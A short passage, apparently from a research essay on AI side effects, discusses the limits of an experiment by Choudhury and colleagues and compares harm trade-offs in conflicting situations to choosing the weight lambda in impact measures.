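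But the experiment always included a safe solution. Choudhury and colleagues did not test what they call *conflicting* situations, in which every way of helping Alice harms somebody else. In such a situation, the agent or whoever reviews its work has to decide how much harm to the other team Alice's task justifies. Designers of impact measures make the same decision when they choose λ.
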